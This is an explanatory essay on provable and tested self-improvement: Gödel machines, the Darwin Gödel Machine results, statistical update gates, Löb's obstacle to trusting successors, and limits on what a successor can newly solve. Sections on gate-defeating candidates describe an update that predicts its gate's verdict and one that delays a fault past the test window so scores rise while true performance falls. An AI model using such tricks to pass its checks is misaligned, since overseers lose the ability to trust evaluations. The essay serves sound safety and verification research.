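If a and b can each take 256 values, then N = 65,536, and with 10,000 examples the difference is at most 2.7 percentage points. If the learner may turn itself into a model with a million bits of adjustable settings, the limit becomes 589 percentage points, which is useless because the difference can't exceed 100. Large networks often do well on new data anyway, but this theorem doesn't explain why. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) and *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) apply this reasoning to agents that modify themselves. Such guarantees hold only if the range of models the agent can reach stays limited.

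### The Gödel machine

Updates to a learning system could have to meet a much stricter requirement than a single bound. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about its surroundings, and its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.
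2. While the problem solver works, the searcher generates pairs, each made up of a rewrite and a proof. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it can't produce an invalid one.
3. The searcher tests whether the proof has reached the target theorem, which is that carrying out this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
4. If it has, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the searcher or both.

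The comparison in step 3 is harder than it looks because the unchanged code would keep searching for rewrites. Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and earns 1 unit of reward an hour. A rewrite would take ten hours, during which it earns nothing, and then raise its earnings to 1.2 an hour. The total would be 990 × 1.2 = 1,188, which is more than the 1,000 it would earn with no rewrite. But if five more hours of searching would turn up a rewrite that also takes ten hours and raises earnings to 1.5 an hour, waiting would yield 5 + 985 × 1.5 = 1,482.5. To make the first rewrite, the machine must prove that it can expect less than 1,188 from continuing to search, which is a theorem about what its own search will find.

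Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and resources, because the machine has already compared that rewrite with waiting for a better one. The machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove, however large. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he says, if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong in practice, since engineers constantly improve systems by testing changes they could never prove useful.

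### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with tests. They argue that, for most changes, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests can confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup, even though adding it might seem certain to help.

The part of the system that changes is an explicit program written in Python. But that program directs a language model whose weights stay fixed, so whether a change helps depends on how the model responds to it. A theorem that the new version solves more tasks would have to be partly about a trained network.

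The system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

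The best agent's score on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini solving the exercises. The agents had, for instance, given themselves more precise editing tools and made several attempts at a task before choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that writes the changes fixed, progress soon levelled off. Building only on the latest version, without an archive, also gave worse results. The improved code also worked with other models, and raised the SWE-bench score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%.

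The best agent's score on the tasks used to select it can overstate its ability. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. Picking the highest scorer from dozens of agents on so few tasks partly selects for luck.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox and did not let the agents change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They warn that if the benchmarks don't measure safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misaligned behavior. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems with fewer fixed parts, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

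*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between proof and ordinary testing. Each update must pass a statistical test, and the tests share an error budget that keeps the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement below, say, 5%. For example, the first proposal could be allowed a 2.5% risk, the next 1.25%, and so on.

Testing whether each new version is better than the last takes many tasks. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a rule that accepts a new version only if its average score on m fresh tasks exceeds the old version's by more than √(2 ln(1/δ) / m), where δ is the risk allowed for that proposal. The Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 SWE-bench tasks to score an agent during its search. With 200 tasks, the first proposal would need a gain of over 19 percentage points. Accepting a 5-point gain would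 take about 2,950 fresh tasks for the first proposal and 7,900 for the tenth. The rule's guarantee also assumes that the tests resemble real use, or that someone can say how much they differ.

### A candidate that outwits its gate

No gate, meaning a program that accepts or refuses updates, can always tell improvements from other updates. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* with a candidate update that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. An output of 1 counts as success, and the old version outputs 0. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0 and is no better than the old version. If the gate refuses the candidate, the candidate outputs 1, so the gate has refused an improvement.

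Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem for a gate that judges one update at a time. They also rule out a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and a gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time.

The gate for a and b avoids the problem because two numbers can't run a copy of anything, and because the gate tests a simple bound instead of improvement. A gate that is allowed to refuse good updates also avoids it. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees also hold if each evaluation has a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, since the gate can then run every candidate and compare the scores. But those scores measure only what happens within the limit, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. If each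 test lasted a day, for example, an agent could score slightly higher each time by putting off a fault until the second day.

### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

An agent that relies on proofs faces a different difficulty when it tries to build another agent that relies on proofs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

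Let T be a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T has a proof of φ". One might expect T to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, since that only means that T's proofs are reliable. Löb showed in 1955 that it can't:

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can vouch for its proofs of φ only when it can already prove φ. The argument uses a sentence L that refers to its own provability. Gödel's methods guarantee that, for any φ, there is a sentence L for which T proves

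L ↔ (□L → φ).

- Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → φ has a proof too. T can also confirm that the proof of L exists, so □L has a proof. Combining these gives a proof of φ. T can carry out this whole argument itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
- Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with the previous step, this means that T proves □L → φ.
- L is equivalent to □L → φ, so T proves L.
- Since L now has a proof, T proves □L. With □L → φ, it proves φ.

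Suppose agent A acts only after proving in T that the action is safe. It considers building agent B, which is better at finding proofs but follows the same rule in the same logic. A can prove from B's code that if B takes an action x, then □Safe(x), meaning that T proves x is safe. To approve B, A needs to prove that if B takes x, then Safe(x). The missing step is □Safe(x) → Safe(x), for every action x that B might take.

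Löb's theorem implies that T proves that step only for actions it can already prove safe. If T proved it for "crush the operator's hand", T would also prove that crushing the operator's hand is safe. A would therefore have to prove B's possible actions safe in advance, which would leave little point in building B. A Gödel machine faces the same difficulty in replacing its own proof searcher.

Restricting B to short proofs doesn't remove the phenomenon. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a program cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate. The theorem implies that two copies of this program both cooperate once the limit on proof length is large enough.

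Researchers have found several ways round the obstacle, each with a cost.

- **A weaker logic for each successor.** A stronger logic can prove a weaker one reliable, so A can approve B if B's logic is weaker. The next successor's must be weaker still, so the chain eventually runs out, and later agents can prove less.
- **An endless chain of theories.** Yudkowsky and Herreshoff built a sequence of theories in which each trusts the next, on the condition that a certain number does not encode a contradiction in standard set theory. The chain never runs out, but the first theory proves that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician believes.
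- **A countdown.** In another of their constructions, trust depends on an unspecified number k that drops by one with each generation. People outside the system can take k to be as large as they like. The agent can trust its successors only while k is positive, and it is unclear what k should mean to a real agent.
- **Probabilities.** An agent can assign probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a partial way round, and itself settles for approximate trust in successors over a limited period.
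- **A weaker logic of belief.** Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the conditions that produce the theorem, one of which is that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Weakening the axioms can block the derivation. But provability in ordinary arithmetic meets all the conditions, so this doesn't help an agent that acts on ordinary mathematical proofs.
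- **A successor that doesn't act.** *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) suggests letting B prove theorems while A decides what to do, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. This gives up some of the successor's independence.

The obstacle doesn't apply to checking a finished proof. Suppose B supplies a program and a proof that the program's output stays between −1 and 1. A can reach the same conclusion by checking every step, without relying on a general principle that whatever has a proof is true. Each later program can come with its own proof for A to check.

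People who rely on this chain must believe that T is reliable. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since it limits only what T can prove about itself. Relying on con-leche, the verified Lean checker, requires a similar belief, because its proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Requiring a fixed checker to pass each new version's proof before that version runs therefore avoids the obstacle. Replacing the checker is difficult, because a proof in the old logic can't by itself justify moving to an equally strong or stronger logic.

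### What a successor must change to do something new

An update can make a system better at finding acceptable answers or change which answers count as acceptable. Benchmark scores may rise in both cases, but Lu provides a way to tell the two apart.

Lu describes each version of a system by its tasks, a definition of a correct answer, a final checker, and rules about what help and records of its work the system may use. The native reach is the set of tasks for which some answer produced with the default help would pass the checker. The closure frontier is the set of tasks for which some answer would pass using any help the rules permit. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to edit one file by default and up to ten with permission. A repair that needs edits to five files would then be outside its native reach but inside its closure frontier.

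The main theorem shows that the successor's native reach lies entirely within the old frontier if two conditions hold. First, with any given record, the successor accepts no task that the old version would have rejected. Second, the old version could have used, with permission, every record the successor can use by default. To see why this is enough, consider that the successor accepts each task in its native reach with some record it can use by default. The old version could have used that record with permission, by the second condition, and would have accepted the task with it, by the first. The task was therefore already in the old frontier.

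A successor can therefore solve a task outside the old frontier only if the checker or the permissions have changed. Lu fairly calls this result elementary, but it gives an auditor two specific changes to look for.

Lu illustrates it with small programs built as trees of AND, OR and XOR gates. A program with eight inputs has seven gates, all AND at first. The old rules let a repair agent change only the four gates next to the inputs, which allows 3⁴ = 81 different programs. Letting it change all seven allows 3⁷ = 2,187. When the agent could change all seven, telling it which input its last attempt got wrong cut the average number of calls to the checker from 1,094 to about 10, but did not change which tasks it could solve.

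Changing the permissions let the agent build programs that the old rules excluded, which better searching could not do. Suppose the target is (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄), and the old rules fix the top gate as AND. For inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, the correct output is 1. The right-hand gate receives two zeros and outputs 0, because AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into 0. The top gate therefore outputs 0 whatever the agent does to the gates below, so no search under the old rules can find a correct program.

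The theorem needs some strong assumptions:

- The checker never accepts a wrong answer.
- If the checker uses randomness, it accepts each fully specified case with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, never in between.
- Answers and records have limited length, and the old and new versions use the same format for records.
- Both versions have the same definition of a correct answer.

A language model acting as the judge can easily break the first assumption by giving a wrong verdict with high confidence. But where the assumptions hold, the guarantee about accepted answers remains valid however the successor learns, provided the checker and permissions stay fixed. Only updates that change the checker or the permissions need a new proof.

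The last assumption is harder to meet for a system with open-ended goals. Lu also proves that if a system must be correct under two possible goals, and no answer to a task satisfies both, it can't give an accepted answer to that task. Better learning doesn't solve this, because the system would still lack information about what people want.

### Networks and programs that learn

Most of these obstacles are the same for networks and explicit programs. Moser and colleagues' candidates can be any combination of weights and code. Löb's theorem applies to the logic in which an agent demands proofs, however the agent finds them. A network that acts without proofs avoids this obstacle but gives up the guarantee. In Lu's framework, a network can propose the answers. Data nobody has seen is equally unpredictable for both.

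An explicit program makes it easier to separate what changes from what stays fixed. In the arm controller, only a and b change, so a proof about the rest of the code remains valid. An ordinary training step changes nearly every weight in a network, so proofs about the old weights no longer apply. Developers can recover some of this separation by freezing most of a network and training a small part, or by putting the network behind a gate.

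An explicit program's advantage over a neural network shrinks as the program learns more, because a table of millions of learned numbers would probably be just as hard to verify.

Instead of learning while in use, the program could send its data back to the laboratory, where a network would write a new version with a new proof. Each version would be a fixed program, but adaptation would be slower. The next release would come too late for an insulin pump that has to adjust to a patient overnight, though the pump could still adjust a few numbers if a gate checked each change.
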